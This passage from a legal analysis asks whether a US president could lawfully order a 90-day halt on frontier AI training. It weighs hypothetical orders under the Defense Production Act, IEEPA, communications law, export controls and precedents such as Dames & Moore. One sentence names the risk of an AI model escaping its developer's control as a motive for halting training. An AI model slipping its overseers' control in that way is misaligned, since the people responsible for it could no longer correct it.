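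This approach would require the government to pay about $300 million to rent this one cluster, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, and to sign similar contracts at every other large cluster in the country. Under the implementing regulations, a company may reject a rated order for a service it does not perform unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that keeps all its chips for itself could reject an order on that ground, though a cloud provider that rents out chips could not easily do so. The defence work would also have to be real, because a court would be suspicious if the Pentagon rented 70,000 chips and left them switched off.

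| Version of order B | Main support | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders for most of a cluster, for real defence work | The priority power, which agencies use regularly | One |
| Allocation of scarce chips to named defence or infrastructure users, with both findings | The allocation power and Korean War rationing | Probably one |
| Ban on large runs, with both findings but no other use for the chips | The wording about conditions | Probably two, unless other evidence shows that Congress opposed a halt |
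| The same ban without the findings | Very little | Probably three, because the president would be ignoring a condition Congress set |

The last two versions differ because of Justice Clark's rule against bypassing a statutory procedure.

Order B could move up the table if a cyberattack left the military or hospitals short of computing power, because both findings would then be easy to make and there would be an obvious place to send the chips. It could move down if the president signed an order allocating chips to grid security and then told reporters that he had shut down AI training, because challengers would quote him in their complaint.

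### The December expiry

The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress had renewed its provisions at least 53 times by August 2026. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Since then Congress has extended it three times, first to 30 January 2026, then to 30 September, and then to 11 December through section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on 2 September. The Act is therefore in force on 5 December 2026 and due to expire six days later.

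In July the House passed its version of the annual defence policy bill, which includes a longer renewal of the DPA, through 2031 (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The vote on the whole bill was 216 to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with another stopgap funding bill, and said the text might be released that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Either part of the package could include a DPA extension. If the package fails, the pending bills will expire when a new Congress takes office in January.

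The most detailed proposal for renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April. Its only provision on AI would create an emerging technology subcommittee within the committee of officials that coordinates use of the DPA. The subcommittee would choose which technologies to cover after considering several fields, including AI and semiconductors. It would study their effects on national defence and how agencies and companies could use them to improve efficiency and fill gaps in supply, but it would have no power to stop anything. If Congress passed this text, the government could argue that Congress had linked AI to national defence, while a challenger could argue that Congress had considered AI in the same statute and asked only for a study.

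The changes to section 101 would matter more to order B. Representative Warren Davidson offered them in June as an addition to the defence bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). The House's renewal through 2031 probably follows that text. The amendment would delete "or appropriate" from the main powers, so the president would have to consider an order necessary. Control of general civilian distribution would require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency as well as the two existing findings. Such control could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

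A president could comply with these limits, because Order B lasts only 90 days and he can declare a national emergency himself. The time limit slightly helps his case, since it implies that the section permits control of civilian distribution. It leaves open whether distribution includes keeping a material away from a use altogether. The amendment would also raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. Either amount is tiny beside the cost of a frontier training run, so the threat of a criminal conviction would have to be the main deterrent.

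If the Act lapses, order B loses its statutory basis, because section 101 is not among the four sections that continue after an expiry (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). When the Act lapsed in 2025, the loss of the authority to issue rated orders probably had the widest effect on government contractors, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025).

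If the president signed order B on 5 December, it would run until 5 March 2027, 84 days past the Act's current expiry date. The government might argue that an allocation made while the Act was in force stays valid for its full term. A company would answer that officials cannot enforce a command under a power they no longer have, and would probably be right. The version based on contracts should hold up better, because a company that had already agreed to rent out its chips would still have to perform the contract, even if the contract lost its legal priority.

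After a lapse, the government would have to rely on another statute or on the president's constitutional powers. The lapse alone would not put order B in category three. In 1953 Congress chose which of the Act's powers to keep and which to drop, whereas an expiry in December 2026 would result from a dispute over spending and the Iran war. Congress also restored the Act after both earlier lapses. Without better evidence that Congress opposed a halt, order B would fall into category two, with order A.

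## Testing emergency economic and communications laws

Order C relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA has no expiry date, so a lapse of the DPA would not affect it. Unlike the DPA's allocation power, it expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. But Congress wrote IEEPA for foreign threats and foreign property, and an American company training a model on its own chips may involve neither.

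Congress created IEEPA in 1977 by splitting up the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had come to use in peacetime as well as in war. Presidents now use it mainly for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act. The paper concludes that existing laws could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI. A 90-day stop would require less legal authority than such a system.

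### A declared emergency and a foreign threat

The president must first declare a national emergency, which is easy. He publishes a proclamation and names the emergency powers he intends to use. He can renew the emergency after a year, and Congress can end it sooner only by passing a law, which he can veto.

The president might not need to declare a new emergency. In 2015 President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity directed from abroad. Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI when he told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have made cloud companies report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. This is the nearest precedent for order C, because the government treated renting out chips for AI training as covered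 by IEEPA. But the rule was only a proposal, and it would have required identity checks and reports rather than a halt.

The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that arises "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a tariff case, the US Supreme Court summarised this as a threat originating "primarily" abroad. That wording is stricter, since a substantial part can be less than half, so government lawyers would do better to quote the statute.

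A foreign developer training a hacking model in a rented Virginia data centre would meet either version. The risk of foreign spies stealing an American model arguably would too, since a model that is never trained cannot be stolen. But the risk that an American model escapes its American developer's control arises at home, even if the model later does harm overseas. A president worried mainly about loss of control would therefore have to base his emergency on some other danger.

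A president who declared an emergency to halt AI training might avoid judicial review of that declaration. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a president's declaration of an emergency, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the point.

The president's measures must also "deal with" the threat, and order C could backfire. Suppose the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example rents 30,000 chips to a foreign developer and trains its own model on the other 70,000. At 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second, the owner needs about 41 days to reach 10^26 operations. If order C ends the rental and the owner uses all 100,000 chips, it needs only about 29 days. The order would then stop a foreign run but speed up an American one, which is a serious problem if the president fears frontier training in general and not just foreign developers.

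### Property with a foreign interest

IEEPA applies to "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The phrase "any interest" favours the government because an interest can be much less than ownership. Order C's reach would still depend on how a developer had arranged its chips and finances.

| Training run | Foreign interest | Could order C stop it? |
|---|---|---|
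| A foreign developer rents chips in an American data centre | The developer's rights under the rental contract | Yes |
| An American developer rents chips from a foreign owner | The owner's chips | Yes |
| An American developer borrows from a foreign bank, with its chips as security | The bank's claim on the chips | Probably |
| An American developer has a few foreign shareholders | Shares in the company, which owns the chips | Doubtful |
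| An American developer uses its own chips and American money | None | No |

The third case is fairly strong because the bank's claim is an interest in the chips. Still, it would be odd to stop one run and allow an identical one because the two companies had borrowed from different banks. The shareholder case is weaker because a shareholder owns part of the company, and the company owns the chips. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, a president could use IEEPA to control most large American companies, and a court would probably want better evidence that Congress intended this.

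The fact that many AI chips come from abroad doesn't help the president either, because the foreign manufacturer normally has no interest left in a chip once an American buyer has paid for it. The president could block imports of new chips, but a developer with a full data centre could train for 90 days without them.

The president might try to stop a wholly domestic training run indirectly. IEEPA lets him act through licences, so he could forbid developers to deal with foreign customers and then license those dealings for any developer that paused its large runs. Bullock and colleagues describe a milder version, in which American companies would have to undergo safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad. A developer with a lot of foreign revenue would probably comply. If it sued, it could argue that the president was using its foreign customers to control its work at home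 rather than to deal with a foreign threat. The argument would be strongest if the president's stated concern did not involve those customers.

### What the president may do with that property

Once there is a foreign interest, the president's powers are broad. In her opinion in the tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in the main provision, such as "regulate", "prevent" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing to which they apply, such as "use" and "transfer". Combining them gives 99 permitted actions, including prohibiting the use of chips that a foreign developer has rented.

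Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that in 1941 Congress had let the president take over foreign-owned property and use it for the United States, but left that power out of IEEPA in 1977. Order C does not need that power because it only blocks deals and does not take the chips.

IEEPA also has exemptions, including one for personal communications and one for "information or informational materials". During his first term, Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, but federal courts blocked him because the second exemption bars the president from regulating such materials even indirectly. Congress then passed a separate law in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*).

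For order C, the exemption matters most at the beginning and end of a training run. A foreign developer may send text and images to an American data centre as training data, and later take home the finished model's weights. The training data looks like informational material. Lawyers disagree about whether the weights are too, and Bullock and colleagues treat the question as open. A careful drafter would therefore ban the rental of computing power and leave data transfers alone. The developer could still argue that the ban indirectly stops it from exporting a model. The government would answer that the model does not exist yet, and that selling computing time is a service, like renting out a factory. That answer is probably good enough, but the TikTok cases leave some doubt.

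### The tariff ruling

In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. The combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Small businesses and 12 states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, but only Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B had a majority, with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joining him. In those parts he explained that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax. The government could not name any statute in which "regulate" included a power to tax. Reading "regulate" in IEEPA to include taxation would also have let the president tax exports, which the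 Constitution forbids. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Parts II-A-2 and III, where Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. In his view, vague or general words could not provide the clear authorisation the doctrine requires. The Court had earlier used this reasoning to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Roberts thought the tariffs were bigger than either, since the government cited projections that they would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. He refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers tend to produce emergencies.

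Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. A tariff would be the only tax among the 99 actions on her list. The other 98 let the president penalise, restrict or control foreign commerce, and none of them raises revenue.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He noted that the government relied only on category one of the Youngstown framework. He thought the case belonged there because presidents have long used tariffs, quotas and embargoes to regulate imports. He found it absurd that a president could block every Chinese product but could not charge a $1 tariff on one.

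He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. He relied on a footnote in Robert Jackson's concurrence, where Jackson observed that the Court lets Congress delegate more freely in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. The footnote supports him only partly, because it concerns how much power Congress may delegate, while the tariff case was about how much it had delegated.

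### What the ruling means for a ban

The ruling mostly helps order C. The tariffs failed because IEEPA never mentions taxes, but the statute does include the word "prohibit." In a part of the opinion that six justices joined, Roberts gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what the statute's verbs allow. Kavanaugh noted that nobody disputed the president's power to impose a total embargo. These remarks were not part of the holding, but it is hard to see how a court could ignore the word "prohibit." Under IEEPA, a president could probably ban foreign developers from training on American chips, even though he could not tax them for it.

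Order C should therefore fall in category one where a foreign developer rents the chips or a foreign company owns them. A challenger would still cite the major questions doctrine, and Kavanaugh's dissent contains a useful list of what courts look for:

- whether the executive has found a new power in an old law
- how earlier administrations read the law
- whether the action matches the official's usual responsibilities
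- whether the wording is cryptic

Order C does well on most of these when it blocks a foreign rental. Presidents have used IEEPA to prohibit foreign transactions for decades, its wording is plain, and dealing with foreign threats is an ordinary part of a president's job. Banning AI training would be a new use of an established method.

The analysis changes if the government stretches order C to cover an American developer with a few foreign shareholders. The government would then be using a sanctions law to stop domestic research for the first time, relying on the words "any interest". The likely votes would change too. By Kavanaugh's count, six of the nine justices would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs, because the three dissenters (Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito) would not apply it there and three others do not accept it at all. But the dissenters have applied it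 in domestic cases, so if they saw a training ban as a domestic matter, there could be six votes for requiring clear authorisation. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America, whereas this order would apply to a model that an American company was training in Texas. A DPA order that simply banned large training runs would face the same problem.

Thomas would be even harder to persuade. In a separate dissent, he argued that Congress may give the president its power over foreign trade, but not its power to regulate interstate trade through rules that deprive people of liberty or property. On that view, even a clearly worded statute might not let the president ban AI training within the country. No other justice joined his dissent.

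Barrett and Gorsuch also disagree about how much clarity the doctrine requires. Gorsuch wants a clear statement from Congress, while Barrett looks for the most natural reading in context and would accept less obvious clues. The difference would matter in a close case, such as the one involving the foreign bank.

### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president shut down certain equipment after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. Unlike IEEPA, it does not require a foreign threat or a foreign owner, so it might apply where IEEPA does not. Bullock and colleagues summarise subsection (c) as covering electronic "devices", possibly including computers and servers, though they think the government is unlikely to use it for AI.

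The statute's wording is narrower than that summary. The shutdown power covers radio stations, as well as devices that emit radio-frequency energy and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was worried about enemy aircraft homing in on American signals. Computer chips emit some radio-frequency energy, but pilots could not navigate by it.

Subsection (d) covers wire communication and might apply to a data centre's network connections, but only during a war or threat of war. Cutting those connections would disrupt a training run spread across several sites, but a run inside a single building could continue because its chips would still have power and be able to communicate with each other.

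An order based on section 606 would also be easy to challenge under the major questions doctrine, because the president would be using a law about radio and telephones to stop a kind of research that did not exist when Congress wrote it. If the order relied on section 606 alone, it would almost certainly fall outside category one.

### Export controls

Export controls fit AI better, but they too are hard to apply to a domestic training run. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave them a permanent statutory basis. For the previous 17 years, presidents had maintained them under IEEPA because the older export statute had expired. The president can restrict exports on national security or foreign policy grounds without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department runs the system and can act quickly. On 26 August 2022 it sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, effective immediately,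 to export certain chips to China and Russia.

The government used export controls for its June 2026 directive on two finished Anthropic models. Those controls are harder to apply to training, which may involve no export. The government's best argument is that "export" has a wide legal meaning. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, and AI developers employ many foreign researchers. Commerce could require a licence before those researchers saw the code or weights of any run above 10^26 operations, and then refuse to grant it.

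This would hurt the developer but would not halt training. A developer knows much more about its own staff than Anthropic knew about its users in June, so it could move the foreign researchers to other work and continue the run with everyone else. How much that slowed the run would depend on what work those researchers had been doing. The controls also do not apply to software that a company has published openly, so a developer might escape some of them by releasing its code, an outcome the president is unlikely to want.

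Other rules restrict what Americans may do even when no product crosses a border. Americans need a licence to "support" certain foreign activities, including work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the military intelligence operations of certain countries. "Support" includes performing any contract or service that a person knows may assist these activities. A cloud company that knowingly rented chips to a foreign military intelligence agency would need a licence under these rules, but an American developer building a general-purpose model for American customers normally would not.

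In the 1990s a federal appeals court held that export rules on publishing encryption software violated the First Amendment. A court would probably see less of a free speech problem in a ban on AI training, because the ban restricts running computers and does not stop anyone from publishing.

An order that stayed within the scope of the export-control laws would fall in category one, but it could still be challenged. Del Terzo argues that Gorsuch's reasoning could apply to the restrictions on civilian chips, because the power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress, as the taxing power does. He thinks the president has a stronger case for restricting military technology, where the role of commander in chief carries some authority of its own. Frontier models have both civilian and military uses, so both the government and its challengers would have an argument.

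### When the statutory claim fails

If the government loses its argument over a statute, the order no longer falls in category one, but the government can still try to defend it under category two or three. In the tariff case, the government had conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so once its IEEPA argument failed, the tariffs failed too. For Del Terzo, the central question under Gorsuch's approach is whether the president has any independent power over the subject without the statute.

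The category of a halt order would depend on why the statute did not authorise it. If a court found that a run involved no foreign property, it would be deciding only that IEEPA did not grant the power. Congress might still have left the matter open, which would put order C in category two for that run, much like order A. The government could add that in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of legal claims against Iran after finding that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension.

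The president's legal position is worse if the order violates one of IEEPA's exemptions. Congress denied him power under IEEPA to restrict informational materials, so an order that used the statute to do so would fall in category three. Under Justice Clark's rule on bypassed procedures, the same is probably true if he used IEEPA's powers without declaring an emergency. A challenger might also argue that Congress, by limiting IEEPA to foreign property, meant to deny the president any similar power over domestic property. That inference is possible but weak, because a law about foreign threats would naturally be limited to foreign property.

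The drafter of Order C should prepare for these outcomes by covering foreign renters, foreign-owned chips and domestic developers in separate sections, and by stating that each section stands if a court strikes down another. The order should cite both the president's constitutional powers and IEEPA, so that government lawyers have another argument if they lose on the statute. If a court held that IEEPA does not reach domestic developers, the ban on renting chips to foreign developers could stay in force for the rest of the 90 days.

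## Reading congressional silence and past practice

Order A cites no statute, so the president would try to defend it in category two, where Congress has left the matter open. Orders B and C could also fall into category two if their statutory claims failed. Jackson gave courts little guidance on such cases. Coenen and Sullivan (2021), in *The Elusive Zone of Twilight*, find that the Supreme Court has added little since. They describe courts avoiding the question by following an earlier case that looks similar or by dismissing the lawsuit as unsuitable for judges.

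The closest example is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a presidential measure that no statute directly authorised. It did so because it inferred Congress's consent from related statutes and from acquiescence, meaning Congress's long toleration of similar measures. Lawyers defending an order to halt AI training would probably start with this case.

### The Iran settlement

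On 4 November 1979 Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared an emergency under IEEPA and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. In December the American company Dames & Moore sued Iran, its atomic energy organisation and several Iranian banks for about $3.4 million it said it was owed for site studies for a nuclear power plant. A federal court attached some of the banks' property, holding it as security in case the company won.

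Carter reached a deal with Iran on 19 January 1981, the day before the hostages came home. Marks and Grabow write in *The President's Foreign Economic Powers After Dames & Moore v. Regan* that the deal freed 52 hostages and consisted of three agreements, none of which the Senate approved. The United States promised to end American lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to a new international tribunal for binding arbitration. In February, President Reagan ratified Carter's orders carrying out the deal and suspended all claims that could go to the tribunal. Dames & Moore then sued the US government.

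Justice William Rehnquist wrote in the opinion that IEEPA authorised two of the president's measures, cancelling the attachments and making banks hand over the frozen assets. The statute lets a president "nullify" or "compel" a transfer of property in which a foreign country has an interest. These measures therefore fell in category one, and the company could not overcome the strong presumption in their favour.

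Suspending the claims was harder to justify. A company's claim that Iran owes it money exists whether or not a court is holding Iranian property as security, so power over the property did not include power over the claim. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which directs the president to use whatever means short of war he thinks necessary to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. Congress passed the Act because some countries were refusing to recognise the American citizenship of immigrants and were forcing them to return, a different problem from the one in Iran, though the Act's wording seems to fit both. It was also unclear whether Congress meant to allow more than reprisals against the offending country. Rehnquist therefore declined to treat the Act as specific authorisation.

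### How the Court filled the gap

Rehnquist still thought the two statutes were relevant, because they showed Congress was willing to give presidents broad discretion in this area. He reasoned that Congress cannot foresee every crisis, so its failure to grant a particular power does not prove it objects to the president using that power, especially in foreign policy and national security. Related statutes might even invite the president to act, at least if nothing suggested that Congress disagreed and it had long accepted similar conduct.

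The record of earlier settlements met the second condition. Presidents had often settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, which doesn't require a Senate vote. They had made at least ten such settlements since 1952, and had sometimes disposed of claims without asking the citizens who held them.

Congress had also passed laws that assumed presidents could settle claims against foreign governments. In the International Claims Settlement Act of 1949, it created a commission to distribute the money from a settlement with Yugoslavia and from any later settlements. It amended the Act several times, including once to divide an $80 million settlement with China. In 1976 it told the commission to assess claims against East Germany before any settlement existed, so that the president could negotiate a better one. Congress objected to one agreement and required its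 renegotiation, but Morrison (2013) notes in *The Sounds of Silence* that its complaint was apparently about the amount of money, not the method. This is fairly good evidence of acquiescence, because Congress clearly knew about the practice and could object when it wanted to.

Congress did not oppose the Iran agreement either. It held hearings but passed no law or resolution against the deal, and a Senate committee called the new tribunal vitally important.

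A lawyer can derive a test from this reasoning for orders that no statute authorises. The president needs closely related statutes that suggest Congress wanted him to have wide discretion, a repeated practice that Congress knew about, and no sign that Congress opposed what he did. The evidence was strong on all three points in 1981. Rehnquist also relied on earlier decisions recognising that presidents have some power of their own to make executive agreements. The claimants whose suits were suspended also had an alternative, and Order A gives developers nothing comparable. The claimants could take their cases to the tribunal, and any claim outside its jurisdiction would revive in the American courts.

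### From categories to a spectrum

Rehnquist found Jackson's three categories useful but thought real cases fell along a "spectrum running from explicit congressional authorization to explicit congressional prohibition". A statute that does not quite cover a measure can therefore still move it towards the authorised end. This helps a president whose statutory argument fails, as order C's might. But evidence that Congress disapproved can also count against him, even if it never banned the measure.

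When Congress has passed laws on a subject without authorising what the president did, judges can count those laws for or against him. In 1952 the concurring justices counted laws on labour disputes and plant seizures against Truman's seizure. The Court treated laws on hostages and foreign property as support for the president's suspension of claims in 1981. Bellia quotes the legal scholar Harold Koh, who thought that decisions including the 1981 Iran case "dramatically alter" how Jackson's framework applies in foreign affairs. She also cites Gordon Silverstein's argument that courts had softened the barriers between the categories.

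The two cases are easier to reconcile than the critics suggest. Congress had given Truman other procedures for the same problem and had voted down a seizure power. Nobody showed that Carter or Reagan had bypassed a procedure for settling claims, and Congress had set up a commission to handle the results of earlier settlements. But the critics are right that the framework leaves judges considerable discretion. For example, a judge could see the DPA's allocation power as a sign that Congress trusts presidents to direct industry in a crisis, or as a procedure that order A bypasses.

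The Court tried to limit the decision's influence. Rehnquist wrote that the justices were laying down no general guidelines and were not giving presidents unlimited power to settle claims. In the 2026 tariff case, the government cited the Iran case in support of its tariffs, but Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of the opinion that six justices joined, called the earlier decision "exceedingly narrow" and quoted five of its own warnings in a footnote. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a case about an international court's judgment, had already described the necessary practice in stricter terms. Order A would be a poor candidate for extending such a decision, because it regulates domestic companies and does not settle a dispute with another country.

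### Taft's oil order

*United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), which Frankfurter used as a benchmark in the steel case, is the precedent that looks most like a halt order. In it, the U.S. Supreme Court let President Taft stop private parties from doing something Congress had expressly allowed.

An 1897 statute let American citizens claim public land containing oil for a nominal sum. Oil could drain from one plot to the next, so each operator had a reason to pump quickly. The navy was using more and more oil, and in September 1909 the director of the Geological Survey warned that the government would lose its oil lands within months and have to buy back oil it had practically given away. Ten days later Taft temporarily withdrew the public land within an area of about 3 million acres in California and Wyoming, to give Congress time to pass a new law. Claims that were already valid could go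 ahead. Prospectors drilled on some of the withdrawn land anyway, and the government sued the companies that had taken over their well.

The justices relied on the 252 earlier orders, none of them authorised by statute: 99 for Indian reservations, 109 for military purposes and 44 for bird reserves. They did not decide whether Taft would have had this power if no president had used it before. They also had unusually good evidence that Congress knew about such orders. In 1902 the Senate asked which lands officials had withdrawn and on what authority. The Land Office sent a list of about 100 orders and claimed a long-recognised power to make them, and Congress did nothing to stop the practice. Justice Joseph Lamar wrote that a president cannot create a power just by using it repeatedly, but that a long practice Congress knows about and accepts raises a presumption that Congress has consented.

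Taft's order is an attractive precedent for someone drafting order A because it was temporary, was meant to give Congress time to legislate, and interrupted a race in which any company that slowed down alone would have lost out to the others. Most of Lamar's reasoning, however, depended on the government owning the land. He compared Congress to a landowner and the president to the agent in charge, who may hold land back from sale if the owner knows and never objects. He also stressed that the withdrawal injured no private interest, because nobody had a right to the land before making a valid claim to it, whereas order A would stop developers from using chips they already own.

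Later decisions did not extend the oil case far. In a 1942 case about land that presidents had set aside for a Sioux reservation, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress's acquiescence had given presidents the power to withdraw public land from sale, but not to grant the tribe an interest in the land for which the government would owe compensation. Acquiescence in one practice therefore did not authorize a closely related one.

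Jackson himself had used the theory more generously the year before, as attorney general. A 1910 statute had given presidents an express but limited power to withdraw land, and Jackson advised that their older, implied power had survived it. According to the *History of Public Land Law Development*, he relied partly on Congress's acquiescence in how presidents and the Interior Department had read the statute since it passed. An established practice can therefore survive a later statute on the same subject, which would help a president who could point to such a practice.

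The oil case supports order D much more strongly than order A. Federal computers belong to the government, and refusing to let anyone use them for a large training run is quite similar to refusing to sell public land.

### Halts to research and offshore wind

More recent presidents have stopped both research and industrial projects, but they did so through funding, public property or statutes.

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous or contagious. The pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and lasted until December 2017. Its purpose was close to that of an order halting AI training, since the government feared what the research might create. But the administration asked researchers without federal money to stop and did not order them to.

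President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. He told agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries, and to suspend such funding at home until a new policy was ready. For research without federal funding, he asked for a strategy within 180 days and told officials to propose legislation to fill any gaps in their legal authority. A challenger to order A would quote that instruction. Trump did not concede that he had no power over private laboratories, but he did not order them to stop, even though an accident there could be just as deadly as one in a federally funded laboratory.

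The offshore wind halts put far more pressure on private companies. On 20 January 2025 Trump withdrew federal offshore waters from new wind leasing, under a statute that lets presidents withdraw unleased areas. He also told agencies to stop issuing permits for wind projects while they reviewed their practices. In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the permit freeze, largely because the agencies had not justified it.

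The Interior Department also stopped projects already under construction. It halted Empire Wind, off New York, in April 2025 and lifted the order in May. It halted Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, in August, and a judge let work resume in September. On 22 December it suspended five projects, including those two, for 90 days, based on classified national security findings. A judge issued the first injunction against that suspension three weeks later, and by early February 2026 judges had let all five resume.

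These suspensions resemble the sample orders in length and in their appeal to national security, so the government's losses should worry anyone drafting order A. But those losses do not show how a court would treat a claim of inherent power. The developers were building on federal leases, the department relied on its powers under the offshore leasing statute, and the judges mainly considered whether the department had adequately explained its decisions.

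| Halt | What it rested on | Did it order private work on private property to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil land withdrawal, 1909 | Public property and long practice | No |
| Gold mine closures, 1942 | A statute on scarce materials | Yes |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Federal funding | No, it only asked |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | Federal funding | No |
| Offshore wind halts, 2025–2026 | A statute and federal leases | No, the sites were federal |

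Only the gold mine order shut down private businesses on their own property, and the government cited a statute for it.

### Applying the test to order A

In none of these examples did a president stop private research, done with private money and equipment, without a statute. The government's best response would be to describe the practice more broadly, and say that presidents have often paused a risky activity while officials or Congress worked out new rules. That description fits the oil, virus and wind orders fairly well.

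The problem with this kind of argument, Morrison points out, is that almost any two presidential actions are similar if described broadly enough, because in each the president did something that no statute clearly authorised and Congress did not object. He asks whether a five-day order, or an order to a single company making a part for missile defence, would have counted as similar to the steel seizure. He doubts that judges have a workable standard for deciding.

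The decided cases support describing past practice narrowly. In 1952 Frankfurter refused to treat Taft's withdrawals of public land as comparable to seizing a factory. The 1942 decision distinguished withdrawing land from granting an interest in it, and the Iran case concerned a specific type of settlement. If a court described the practice that narrowly for order A, the government would have no examples to cite.

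The government might reply that presidents could not have regularly stopped 10^26-operation training runs, because such runs are so new. That reasonably explains the lack of precedents, but the test still requires past practice. In the tariff case, Roberts treated a "lack of historical precedent" as evidence against the power Trump claimed. That part of his opinion lacked a majority and concerned power under a statute. Still, a lack of precedents should weaken the president's claim more in category two, where past practice may be the main evidence for it.

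The number of precedents matters less than how Congress responded to them. Taft could point to about three earlier orders a year. Carter and Reagan could point to only about one earlier settlement every three years, but Congress had repeatedly passed laws to deal with the results.

The government's case for order A is somewhat stronger on related statutes. The DPA gives presidents wide discretion over scarce materials, and IEEPA gives them wide discretion over foreign property. The government could argue that together these laws show Congress is willing to let presidents control industry in an emergency, but both set conditions that order A does not meet. The government also needs a law like the 1949 claims act. One example might be a law compensating developers for computing time lost during a presidential halt, since Congress would pass it only if it assumed that presidents could order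 a halt. Neither the DPA nor IEEPA contains such a provision, so the government would have to find one in Congress's AI statutes.

The president would also have trouble showing that Congress had accepted the order itself. In the Iran case, Congress had five and a half months to object to the agreement before the Court ruled, but order A would expire after 90 days. If he signed it on 5 December 2026, the old Congress would have only a few weeks to respond before a new one took office in January, and those weeks would include the holidays and a dispute about funding the government. Its silence would be weak evidence of approval, and Congress's silence did not save Truman's order either.

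### Does silence mean anything?

Some scholars, including Morrison, think courts should give congressional silence no weight. Morrison relies mainly on *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which he represented Chadha. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which appeared in more than 200 statutes and let one or both houses of Congress, or sometimes a single committee, overturn an executive decision without passing a new law. Morrison argues that if a vote by one house has no legal force, a failure to vote cannot have any either. He thinks the justices in the Iran case effectively let Congress amend its claims statutes by doing nothing.

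He also lists reasons why members of Congress might stay silent about a presidential action they would consider unlawful. They may not have heard of it or studied its legal basis. They may like the result too much to complain about the method, as with a deal that brought hostages home. A resolution of disapproval has no legal effect unless the president signs it or two-thirds of each house override his veto, and the Supreme Court has made it very difficult for individual members to sue.

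Morrison's example of secret surveillance is particularly relevant to AI. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration wiretapped people without the court approval that a 1978 statute required. It defended itself partly by arguing that it had briefed some members of Congress and that Congress had stayed silent. Those members could not bring staff, take notes or discuss the briefings with each other. A president might describe a dangerous training run to a few congressional leaders in a classified meeting. Even if none of them objected, he would have little basis for claiming that Congress had consented to a halt.

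Bellia's objection is narrower. She denies that silence can create a power but accepts that it may reveal what Congress believes about the president's constitutional powers. She worries that when judges avoid ruling on those powers, they leave the government's lawyers without guidance. Those lawyers deal with questions of presidential power far more often than courts do, and they would probably have to approve a halt order before the president signed it.

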